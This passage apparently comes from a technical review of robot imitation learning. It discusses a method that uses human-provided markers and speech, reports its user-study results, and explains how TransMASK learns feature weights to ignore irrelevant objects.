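People can point out things the robot doesn't control. In one simulated task, the robot had to open a drawer if a light was on and move a sliding door if it was off. The method learned this from 40 demonstrations and did significantly better than most alternatives, although ordinary behaviour cloning also did well. In another task, all the demonstrations showed a red block on the left or right of a table. With 120 demonstrations, the method almost always picked up the block from the middle too, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. Some of that advantage may come from extra images of randomly arranged scenes, which were given to the method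 with the block's position and probably included blocks in the middle.

The user study is a better test of whether the extra information justifies the time it takes to give. Ten people each had five minutes to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations in that time, or about nine with markers and speech. With seven minutes of pooled data, the method succeeded in more than 77 per cent of trials, compared with about 40 per cent for behaviour cloning. The test had only nine arrangements, each tried with three trained policies, and eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before. Even so, the extra information was clearly worth more than two additional demonstrations.

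### Learning which features to ignore

Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, try to find the relevant features without asking anyone. They start with a state $s$ whose entries already describe separate things, such as the positions of individual objects, and multiply it by a learned matrix $M$ to get the policy's input, $z=Ms$. The entries in each row of $M$ add up to one, so giving more weight to one feature takes weight away from the others. The matrix and the policy $\pi$ train together on the usual cloning loss:

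$$\sum_{(s,a)}\tfrac12\lVert\pi(Ms)-a\rVert^2.$$

If a row of weights gives 0.9 to the block the robot should lift and 0.1 to an irrelevant block, moving the irrelevant block by 50 cm changes the policy's input by 5 cm. The expert's action doesn't change, so reducing the irrelevant block's weight tends to lower the loss. The target of a reaching or placing task keeps its weight because the expert's action depends on it. In simulation, the learned weights did concentrate on the robot, the object and its target.

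Parekh and colleagues trained policies on a wooden table and tested them on a marble one under changing lights. Every method lost at least 45 per cent of its performance. TransMASK still did best in nearly all these tests, even though two of its competitors had trained on both tables. Parekh and colleagues report its advantage in changed scenes as "at least 30%" in one place and about 9 per cent in another, perhaps because one figure is relative and the other is in percentage points. They attribute the large drop to general image features in the state, which kept small weights and changed a lot with the new table.

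The method needs no labels from the demonstrator, but it needs a state already divided into separate features. On the real robot, a pretrained segmentation model supplied boxes around the objects. A fixed matrix also can't change its weights when different objects matter at different stages of a task.

TransMASK and *CIVIL* both train a policy directly on the expert's actions. Neither computes a similarity reward or lets the agent practise, so their results don't show whether the features they learn would make such a reward reliable.

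Clean demonstrations would also weaken TransMASK's training signal. Suppose a row gives a weight of 0.1 to the brightness of the background, which is 0.5 in every demonstration. This adds a constant 0.05 to the policy's input. The policy can learn to subtract that constant, so removing the weight wouldn't reduce the loss. If the brightness later rises to 0.9, a policy that works in metres will misjudge the block's position by about 4 cm. If the backgrounds varied across demonstrations, the unwanted weight would increase the loss during training.
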